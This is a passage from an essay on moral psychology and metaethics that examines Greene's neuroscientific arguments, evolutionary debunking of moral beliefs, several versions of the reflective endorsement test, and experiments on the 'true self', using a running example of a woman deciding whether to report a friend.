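Neither Kahane's results nor Gawronski's show that utilitarians are wrong about the footbridge, since a callous person can reach a correct conclusion. But if we discount refusals to push because of what causes them, we should examine the causes of approval just as closely, and one of those causes is indifference to the man on the bridge.

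### Automatic settings and unfamiliar problems

Another of Greene's arguments doesn't depend on showing that any particular feature is irrelevant. He compares the brain to a camera, with emotional responses as its automatic settings and controlled reasoning as its manual mode. The automatic settings for portraits and landscapes are quick and work well in the situations the manufacturer expected. The manual mode is slow and easy to get wrong, but a photographer can use it for almost anything.

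Automatic responses need training, which can come from evolution, culture or personal experience. An animal may fear its predators from birth because of evolution, and many people who have never met a Nazi recoil from a swastika because of culture. A child who touches a hot stove learns from experience not to do it again. But Greene says we are still on our first attempt at stopping global warming, so no culture has had practice at it.

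Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, argues that moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. The philosopher Micah Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, sets out the principle behind Greene's argument. When a moral problem is unfamiliar, meaning that evolution, culture and experience have prepared us badly for it, we should rely less on automatic responses and more on controlled reasoning. Otherwise we would be counting on a "cognitive miracle". Greene offers two signs that a problem is unfamiliar: it arises from recent cultural developments, or people disagree about what to do without disagreeing about the facts.

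The principle is sensible, and a deontologist could accept it, unlike the claim about personal force, but it is hard to apply. In *Neurons and normativity*, Dale (2020) concludes that Greene's notion of unfamiliarity has so many problems that Greene should abandon it. Ruth's case shows one of them. People have long had to decide whether to protect a friend who hurt an outsider, so the situation looks familiar. But people who agree on every fact about Ruth still disagree about what she should do, so it is unfamiliar by Greene's second sign.

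Greene's 2017 paper explains more precisely when to trust an intuition. The philosopher Peter Railton had argued that intuitions can come from sophisticated learning, as when a defence lawyer senses that she is losing the jury, changes her style and wins. Greene agrees, but says that a good intuition requires good data and good training. Good data means enough cases of the kind one will face later. A woman who learned to fish in the Caribbean may manage in the Mediterranean but not on a frozen lake in Manitoba. Good training means feedback that matches one's values, so her instructor has to know whether she wants fish that taste good, fetch a high price or put up a fight.

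Showing that an intuition was learned from unrepresentative cases can discredit it without any controversial moral premise. Outside trolley dilemmas, pushing someone off a bridge almost never saves anyone, so people have learned to dread it from cases unlike the footbridge dilemma. Greene says that such intuitions give "the right answers to the wrong questions". This is a good reason to be less confident about the footbridge, but it applies to strange dilemmas and not to deontological judgements about everyday promises and lies.

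The requirement for good training is harder to apply, because we can't check the feedback without knowing which values it should match. Fifteen years of friendship gave Ruth plenty of data about Paul. Those years trained her well if loyalty is among her values, but badly if she values only impartial concern.

Switching to manual mode doesn't settle the matter either, because planning can't give Ruth an aim. Greene suspects that deontological philosophers mostly use reasoning to justify conclusions they have already reached emotionally. Some may do this, but a utilitarian who weighs five lives against one also relies on a premise she hasn't derived from anything else, that each life counts equally.

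### If evolution discredits loyalty, does it discredit everything?

Some critics consider why people came to make a judgement, not just which features trigger it. Greene gives the example of Joe and Jane, a brother and sister who grew up apart, fell in love as adults and take care not to have children. Many people condemn them. Greene argues that the aversion to incest evolved because children of close relatives are more likely to have genetic diseases. He concludes that we shouldn't condemn Joe and Jane if they run no such risk and we have no other reason to condemn them.

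Lott replies that the evolutionary origin of our aversion to incest doesn't affect whether we should condemn Joe and Jane. He thinks we should stop condemning them unless we can find a good reason to condemn all incest, such as damage to families. He allows only that the evolutionary story might prompt us to look for reasons.

This works when we have reasons apart from the aversion, but people often treat a strong moral feeling as evidence in itself. An evolutionary explanation can weaken that evidence, just as learning that toast sets off a smoke alarm gives someone less reason to leave the house when it sounds. A strong feeling may be the only evidence for some beliefs, such as the belief that agony is bad.

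The philosophers Richard Joyce and Sharon Street apply such explanations to moral beliefs in general. A person who believes there is a cliff in front of her benefits from the belief only if there is one. But people who believe they ought to look after their children will have more surviving descendants whether or not the belief is true, so evolution would have spread it either way. Joyce concludes that none of our moral judgements is justified.

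In a 2006 paper, Street draws a narrower conclusion, aimed at realists who hold that some things are valuable independently of anyone's attitudes. If the way evolution shaped our values had nothing to do with such truths about value, our believing them would be a remarkable coincidence. If evolution instead favoured people who could detect these truths, detecting them must have helped our ancestors reproduce. Street thinks this is a worse scientific explanation than the simpler one, that certain values led people to behave in ways that helped them survive.

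Street's argument is much less of a threat to people who locate the moral standard in human minds, as Yudkowsky does. On their view, evolution helped determine what the standard is, so they can explain why we have some grasp of it without appealing to coincidence. Street holds a view of this kind and treats the argument as a reason to give up realism.

Realists have tried to explain the coincidence. The philosopher David Enoch suggested that if survival is at least somewhat good, evolution would have pushed people towards true beliefs about value by making them value survival. This reply defends our knowledge of moral truths by assuming one. That may not defeat it, since nobody can check human eyesight without relying on sight, but it means the reply doesn't answer Street from morally neutral facts alone.

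Greene and Singer can't use Street's argument as it stands, because they want to discredit deontological judgements and keep utilitarian ones. Berker objects that both are products of evolution. In 2012, Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek answered this kind of objection by arguing that evolution can't easily explain impartial concern for everyone. Evolution should have favoured people who cared about their relatives and allies, not people who think that a stranger's welfare counts as much as their own. They concluded that this belief in impartiality comes from reason. On their view, Ruth should distrust her loyalty to Paul more than the thought that the cyclist matters equally.

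This is the most promising way to discredit some moral beliefs and spare others, but it spares too few of them. Impartial concern means giving everyone's welfare equal weight, but it doesn't define welfare. A utilitarian usually adds that suffering is bad, and evolution can explain that belief well, since animals that didn't mind being injured would have died young. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit Ruth's loyalty, it should also discredit the belief that the cyclist's pain matters. If we keep the belief about pain because it still seems true after careful thought, Ruth can apply the same test to her loyalty.

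### What follows once we grant the moral premise

When everyone accepts that a feature is irrelevant, evidence that it sways people's judgements can show that some of those judgements are wrong. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that juries impose the death penalty in 40 of 100 cases with black defendants, and in 30 of 100 cases with white defendants that match them in every other relevant way. If race ought to make no difference, at least 10 of the 200 decisions are wrong. We can work out this minimum without knowing the right decision in any single case.

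Evidence that an irrelevant factor influences decisions doesn't show which decisions to change. If judges sentence black defendants to death more often than white ones, they could remove the disparity by sparing more black defendants or by executing more white ones. Greene hopes that people who see that personal force is irrelevant will become more willing to push someone in front of a trolley to save others. But Berker reports that by 2008 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the trolley problem famous, had come to think it wrong for a bystander even to divert the trolley with a switch. Treating pushing and switching alike is consistent whether one permits or forbids them.

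Greene's treatment of charity shows that his moral views, rather than the kind of brain process, decide which response he keeps. He borrows Singer's example of a man who could save a child from drowning in a pond but would ruin an expensive suit. Most people think the man would be a monster to walk past, but they don't condemn him for buying the suit instead of giving the money to save a child on the other side of the world. Greene thinks our emotions under-react to the distant child. He treats the strong emotional response to the drowning child as correct and wants to extend it, whereas on the footbridge he wants to override the emotional response. He can defend both choices because they save more lives, but that is a utilitarian reason.

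Even a striking discovery about the brain would need this kind of support. Berker imagines that a region active whenever people make an obvious mistake in logic is also active whenever they have a certain moral intuition. If we found that the intuition involved the same confusion as the mistake, we should give it up because of that confusion. If we found no connection, it would be more sensible to suspect that the region does two different jobs. The location of a thought in the brain is no reason to doubt that killing babies is wrong.

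What Ruth should conclude depends on which premise she accepts. Suppose tests showed that her reluctance to name Paul doubles when she pictures his face. If she thinks a vivid image shouldn't affect what she owes anyone, she has a reason to try picturing the cyclist's face as well, or picturing neither face. Discrediting any reluctance that remained would take a separate argument. But she might think that friendship is owed to a particular person, and that she judges Paul fairly only when she has him clearly in mind. In that case, the tests would have shown her that she judges him best when she pictures his face.

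## Reflective endorsement as the test of what counts

*Reflective endorsement* is approval of one's own motive or judgement after informed thought. Ruth, for example, could sleep, find out how the cyclist is, and then ask herself whether she is content to let Paul's face sway her. If she is, we have a reason to count her attachment among her values, and if she is ashamed of it, we have a reason to leave it out. The test is attractive because the standard seems to come from Ruth herself, and not from a neuroscientist or a utilitarian.

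Philosophers have proposed several versions of the reflective endorsement test, usually to answer a related question, such as what makes a will free or what is good for someone. These versions can lead to different conclusions about whether Ruth's loyalty counts.

### Five versions of the test

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt set out a version that requires no special knowledge. He distinguished wanting to do something, a first-order desire, from wanting to have such a desire, a second-order one. He was mainly interested in the *second-order volition*, which Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines as wanting a particular desire to be your will, meaning the one that succeeds in producing action. Frankfurt's example of a second-order desire without a volition is a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving for a drug, so as to understand them, but doesn't want the craving to make him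 take it. An addict who hates his craving has a volition against it, so when he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he doesn't want to act on. Frankfurt was explaining free will, and he noted that a second-order volition need not express a moral view.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, whether or not the person approves of it. In this process, she repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind at the right moments, without praise, blame or pressure from anyone. Suppose a man dislikes all dogs because one bit him when he was four. Whenever he felt the dislike, he would think of the many gentle dogs he has met. If the dislike faded, it was irrational.

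David Lewis combined approval with information. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), he proposed that something of the right kind is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to mean wanting to want it, and conditions to be ideal when a person has imagined the thing as fully as she can. He also had to say who "we" are, because Ruth and her sister might value different things even under ideal conditions. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes such non-convergence as a recurring problem for theories of this type. The problem is serious if the aim is to find out what is valuable for everyone, but less so if the aim is only to find out what Ruth values.

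In 1986, Peter Railton defined what is good for a person as what a fully informed version of that person, who made no errors of reasoning, would want the actual person to want. In his example, Lonnie feels ill on a journey abroad and wants milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. The fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear drinks. This Lonnie is an adviser choosing for someone in the real Lonnie's condition, so he needn't be thirsty himself. Railton defined moral rightness differently, by giving equal weight to the interests of everyone affected.

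Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) describes an adviser, an idealized version of a person, who has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires that are as coherent as possible. The real person has reason to do whatever the adviser would want her to do. Smith expected the desires of all such advisers to converge. He had explained earlier (Smith 1989) that he was defining rightness while Lewis was defining value in general, so their theories didn't compete. Yudkowsky rejected a summary of his own view that resembles these theories, because he took "right" to refer to a fixed question, not to what an informed person would want.

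| Version | Ruth's attachment to Paul passes if |
|---|---|
| Frankfurt | she wants it to move her, however tired or badly informed she is |
| Brandt | she still has it after repeatedly and vividly considering the facts, even if it embarrasses her |
| Lewis | she would want to want it after fully imagining what such loyalty involves |
| Railton | a fully informed Ruth would want the real Ruth to have it, for her own good |
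| Smith | a fully informed and coherent Ruth would want the real Ruth to act on it |

### What Ruth's adviser would want

To apply Railton's version, we imagine an adviser who starts with Ruth's desires but has slept, reasons without mistakes and knows everything relevant. She knows that the cyclist will be off work for six months, that Paul has never done this before and that a court might send him to prison for a short time. She also knows that if Ruth says nothing, Ruth will find it harder and harder to look at Paul and the friendship will be over within two years, which Ruth didn't consider at the end of her shift. The adviser wants Ruth to call the police, but to tell Paul first and offer to go with him.

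This test sorts Ruth's processes fairly well. We can leave out her tiredness, because the adviser isn't tired, and her belief that silence would save the friendship, because it is false. We can keep her loyalty, because the adviser still has it and it explains why the adviser wants Ruth to speak to Paul first. Loyalty can therefore be one of Ruth's values even though it led her that evening to a conclusion she wouldn't endorse on reflection.

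However, the result depends on the invented facts. Suppose the friendship would survive and Ruth would seldom think about the cyclist again. Railton's adviser is concerned with what is good for Ruth, so she might then want Ruth to keep quiet. That would tell us little about Ruth's morality, because someone can value justice and still be better off ignoring it. We could ask the adviser what she would want Ruth's *moral* judgements to respond to, but we would first have to decide which of the adviser's wants are moral.

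There has to be a fact about what Ruth would want, and critics have doubted that there is one. The adviser doesn't have to exist inside her already, like the inner rational agent that Infante and colleagues criticised.

### The same brain does the reflecting

Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that second-order desires are still only desires. If Ruth wants to protect Paul and also wants to be fair, a third desire about the first two adds to the conflict. She needs some reason to give the third one priority.

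Ruth's loyalty looks like favouritism when she examines it with fairness in mind, and her sense of fairness looks cold when she examines it as Paul's friend. The result may therefore depend on which process she uses to examine the other.

Frankfurt later answered that a person identifies with a desire when she is satisfied with it, meaning she has no active wish to change it. This stops the search for ever higher desires, but people can be satisfied for poor reasons. At the end of a long shift, Ruth may have no wish to change her loyalty because she is too tired to think about it.

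A better reply is that reflection doesn't have to give one process priority over the others. Ruth can picture the hospital ward, remember what Paul has done for her and work out what harm her silence would do. Several processes then contribute, and a conclusion they all support is more secure than one that rests on a single strong feeling. But if the processes still conflict, she has to weigh them, and we had hoped to learn from her reflection how much weight loyalty should get.

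### The order in which the facts arrive

Even if reflection combines everything fairly, its result may depend on what a person considers first. Chappell raised this objection to identifying moral mistakes by whether people would correct them, and it also applies to reflective endorsement.

Suppose we measure Ruth's inclination on a scale from −10 (protect Paul) to +10 (report him), and she starts at 0. Talking to the cyclist moves her by +6, and talking to Paul about his young daughter moves her by −6. Suppose also that once she is 5 or more points from 0, she gives half weight to anything that favors the other side.

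- Cyclist first: 0 + 6 = 6, then 6 − 3 = 3, so she reports Paul.
- Paul first: 0 − 6 = −6, then −6 + 3 = −3, so she protects him.

She has heard the same two people in both cases. Brandt's method of repeatedly going over the facts wouldn't help, because a second round in the same order would take her to 6 in the first case and −6 in the second.

Forbidding Ruth to discount what she hears later would be too strict, because discounting is sometimes sensible. If she has met the cyclist and found him honest, she has some reason to distrust a driver who says that the cyclist swerved. We would need to separate sensible discounting from stubbornness, and we can't do that just from the fact that she discounts.

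One could also accept only the conclusions that Ruth would reach in every order. This cautious approach keeps many of her values, since she would presumably object to running cyclists over for fun no matter who she spoke to first. But it doesn't settle the question about Paul. Chappell suspected that such cases are very common, in which case there may be no facts about what most people's moralities contain.

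We don't know how common they are. Encouraging professional philosophers to reflect didn't make their judgements about trolley cases depend less on the order in which they saw the cases, but people may settle on a view more reliably when they think for years about something that matters to them.

### People whom no argument would move

Chappell's other objection was that a stubborn person couldn't be wrong on this view, and Brandt accepted a version of that consequence. Suppose a man grew up despising a neighbouring people. He learns that what his parents told him was false, meets many of his neighbours and vividly imagines their lives, but still despises them. Brandt's theory counts his contempt as rational because facts and logic have had all the effect on it that they can.

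Smith's version seems to do better, because contempt that no longer rests on any belief may conflict with the man's other desires. If he wants strangers to treat his children decently, for example, he may have trouble explaining why his neighbours' children deserve less. But he could remove the conflict by caring less about children in general. Smith can say that this would be a worse way to become coherent, and most people would agree, but they would be relying on a moral view about children.

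Vivid information can also weaken attitudes that seem sensible. Allan Gibbard, a critic of Brandt, suggested that someone who fully pictured other people's insides might lose all desire to eat with them. We would say that the picture had upset this person in an irrelevant way, not that enjoying dinner with friends had been a mistake.

A defender of reflective endorsement therefore has two options. She can describe the reflection neutrally, in terms of facts, repetition and logic, and accept any result, including the contempt and the ruined dinner. Or she can require the person to respond *reasonably* to the facts, which gives better results but uses a standard of reasonableness that she hasn't derived from the person's brain.

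### Can anyone be fully informed?

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that the idea of a fully informed adviser makes sense. Railton wanted her information to be vivid, so to compare two lives she would have to know what each is like from the inside. Sobel considered two ways she could learn this. If she experiences one life after another, the earlier ones affect the later ones. She couldn't learn what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has never known any alternative, because she would already know the alternatives. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and remembers them all at the end, it is unclear why we should trust an opinion she forms during the shock of remembering them.

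Sobel added that an adviser with such vast experience might see an ordinary life the way we see life after severe brain damage, and think the real person would be better off dead. Rosati argued that how a life feels depends on the character of the person living it, and that no single person could have all the characters required. An adviser who came close would be so different from Ruth that she might reasonably ask why she should care what the adviser wants for her.

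Ruth's adviser would face a small version of the same problem. To know what it is like to keep Paul's secret for thirty years, the adviser would have to know how it feels to a woman who has by then found an excuse for keeping it. Accepting that excuse may sway her advice, but she won't know what that life is like unless she accepts it.

These objections are strong against using full information to rank whole lives, but they matter less for a single decision like Ruth's. She needs to know about a broken hip, a court and a friendship rather than Amish farming, and other people can tell her a good deal about all three. But someone still has to choose which information is relevant, and people who disagree about loyalty will disagree about whether to include the vivid memory of Paul's face.

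### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck, a boy, travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck's conscience troubles him because he believes he is helping to steal Jim from Jim's owner, who never did Huck any harm. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim and meets two men looking for runaway slaves. They ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck can't bring himself to give Jim up, says "white", and afterwards reproaches himself for being weak.

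In 1974 Jonathan Bennett used the episode to show that sympathy can be a better guide than conscience. He pointed out that all of Huck's arguments favour turning Jim in. Huck has only a feeling on the other side, and it never occurs to him that the feeling might be evidence against his principles. Bennett thought people should check their principles against their sympathies, though he accepted that principles should sometimes win.

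Frankfurt's test would exclude Huck's sympathy, the one process that led him to act well, because he doesn't want it to move him. The versions that require information look more promising. If Huck knew more about Jim's abilities and hopes, and understood how slaveholders had arrived at their religious arguments, he might approve of his sympathy and reject his conscience.

That defence assumes that Huck's conscience rests on ignorance. It may, but many slaveholders saw suffering up close for decades without changing their minds. Information would change Huck because he already feels sympathy for Jim. Bennett contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who told SS officers in 1943 that they had seen heaps of corpses and remained decent. Bennett thought Himmler felt some sympathy and overrode it on principle. Himmler knew what he was doing and endorsed it, so under the endorsement test his principles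 count as his own and his sympathy does not.

Endorsement may give the right answer to the membership question. Himmler's principles probably were his values, and horror at them is no reason to describe him as a kind man with a faulty conscience. Endorsement is a much worse answer to the authority question, because no one should let those principles guide anything. Huck's case is harder, since many readers want to say both that his sympathy was right and that it was really his.

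Nomy Arpaly defends that reading without relying on endorsement. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), she argues that Huck's sympathy is a response to Jim's humanity rather than mere squeamishness. During the journey, Huck talks to Jim, hears about his hopes and fears, and comes to see him as a person, although he never concludes that he owes Jim anything. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise for protecting Jim because Jim's humanity is the right reason to do so, even though Huck believes the act is wrong.

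Her account explains why Huck differs from a boy who spares Jim because he is too lazy to paddle. To apply it to someone else, though, we have to know which reasons are right. A defender and a critic of loyalty could agree that Ruth responds to her friendship with Paul, but disagree about whether she is like Huck or like a juror who acquits his cousin.

### Experiments on the "true self"

Readers who think Huck's sympathy reflects his real values might think so partly because they share it. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) reported three studies testing whether people reason this way about another person's *true self*, the ordinary idea of who someone is deep down.

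The third study is the closest to our question. Participants read about a man whose feelings conflicted with his considered beliefs. In one version, he felt strong distaste for people who engaged in homosexual behaviour, but concluded on reflection that homosexuality was perfectly acceptable. In the other, he wanted to sleep with men, but thought on reflection that homosexuality was wrong. The researchers asked participants whether the *belief* was part of his true self.

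Someone who identifies the true self with reflection should say yes in both versions, and someone who identifies it with feeling should say no in both. Instead, liberal participants tended to count the accepting belief, but not the disapproving one, as part of the true self, and conservative participants tended to do the reverse.

People judge what somebody *values* in a similar way. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes an earlier experiment loosely based on Huck. In one version, a man believes in racial equality but sometimes gives in to an urge to discriminate. In the other, he believes in discrimination but sometimes gives in to an urge to treat people equally. Both men wish they could stop, so on Frankfurt's or Lewis's account neither urge is a value. Yet participants tended to say that the first man did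 not value discrimination and that the second did value equality. In related research, participants were also less ready to call someone weak-willed for giving in to a desire that they themselves thought good, so they would probably disagree with Huck's opinion of himself.

*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated the first two of the 2014 studies with 803 Americans, compared with 130 and 201 people in the originals. In the first study, each participant read about four people who changed for the better, four for the worse and four in neutral ways. For each person, they said whether the change came from the true self, from a "surface self" learned from others, or from neither. On average, they chose the true self for 2.72 of the four good changes, 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones.

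People don't regard the true self as purely good, since they found it in more than half of the bad changes. In one case, they even found it more often in the bad change than in the good one. When a boss changed for the worse, 233 of 395 people saw the true self emerging, compared with 180 of 408 when a boss changed for the better.

The second study tested whether the result depends on the participants' own morality. Participants rated, on a nine-point scale, how much a change was due to someone's true self emerging. Some changes were liberal, such as going from denying global warming to supporting the environment, and others were conservative, such as going from atheism to religion.

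| Who was judging | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The gap was much larger than in the original study. Conservatives still gave the liberal changes fairly high ratings, perhaps because these included a greedy person becoming generous, which few conservatives would mind. Lee and Feldman didn't repeat the third study, partly because it involved religion, so the direct comparison of reflection with feeling has less support than the general pattern.

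In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues found this pattern even among people with a low opinion of humanity, and to a similar degree in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia. In *'True self' Journal Club*, an online discussion of this research, two critics suggested that people show it because they are protecting their own reputations or overrating themselves. The reply was that people are just as selective when they judge somebody else, which makes simple vanity a poor explanation.

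### Choosing the judge's own values

These experiments are about how people attribute values, so they can't show that nobody has values or that reflective endorsement is the wrong test. Frankfurt could say that participants were biased and that he was offering something better. But the experiments do weaken a common defense of an account of someone's values, that it seems natural. An account may seem natural to us because it attributes to her the values we would like her to have.

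That applies to Martin. It seemed natural to call him a helper disrupted by hurry. *'True self' Journal Club* includes the argument that the experimenter's instructions in the 1973 experiment were just as external to the relaxed seminary students as to the hurried ones, so if circumstances caused the callous behaviour, they caused the kind behaviour too. Someone who cared more about punctuality than about strangers could call Martin a punctual man whom spare time had made sentimental. We preferred to call him a helper partly because we approve of stopping to help.

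Perhaps "what she really values" is a partly moral expression, as "cruel" is, and participants were using it correctly and without bias when they consulted their own morality. If so, we couldn't find out what Ruth really values by neutral observation, however much we knew about her brain.

Researchers could reduce the influence of their own values by asking people with opposed moral views to classify the same processes, and using only the classifications they agree on. Nearly everyone would probably exclude Ruth's tiredness. They would probably disagree about her loyalty, because those who would protect a friend would see it as part of her true self, while those who would call the police would see her sense of justice that way. Researchers could instead agree in advance to apply Frankfurt's rule to everyone. That would give them a consistent answer about Ruth, but they would also have to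 say that the man who believed in discrimination didn't value equality when he treated people equally, and that Huck didn't value Jim's freedom when he lied to save it.
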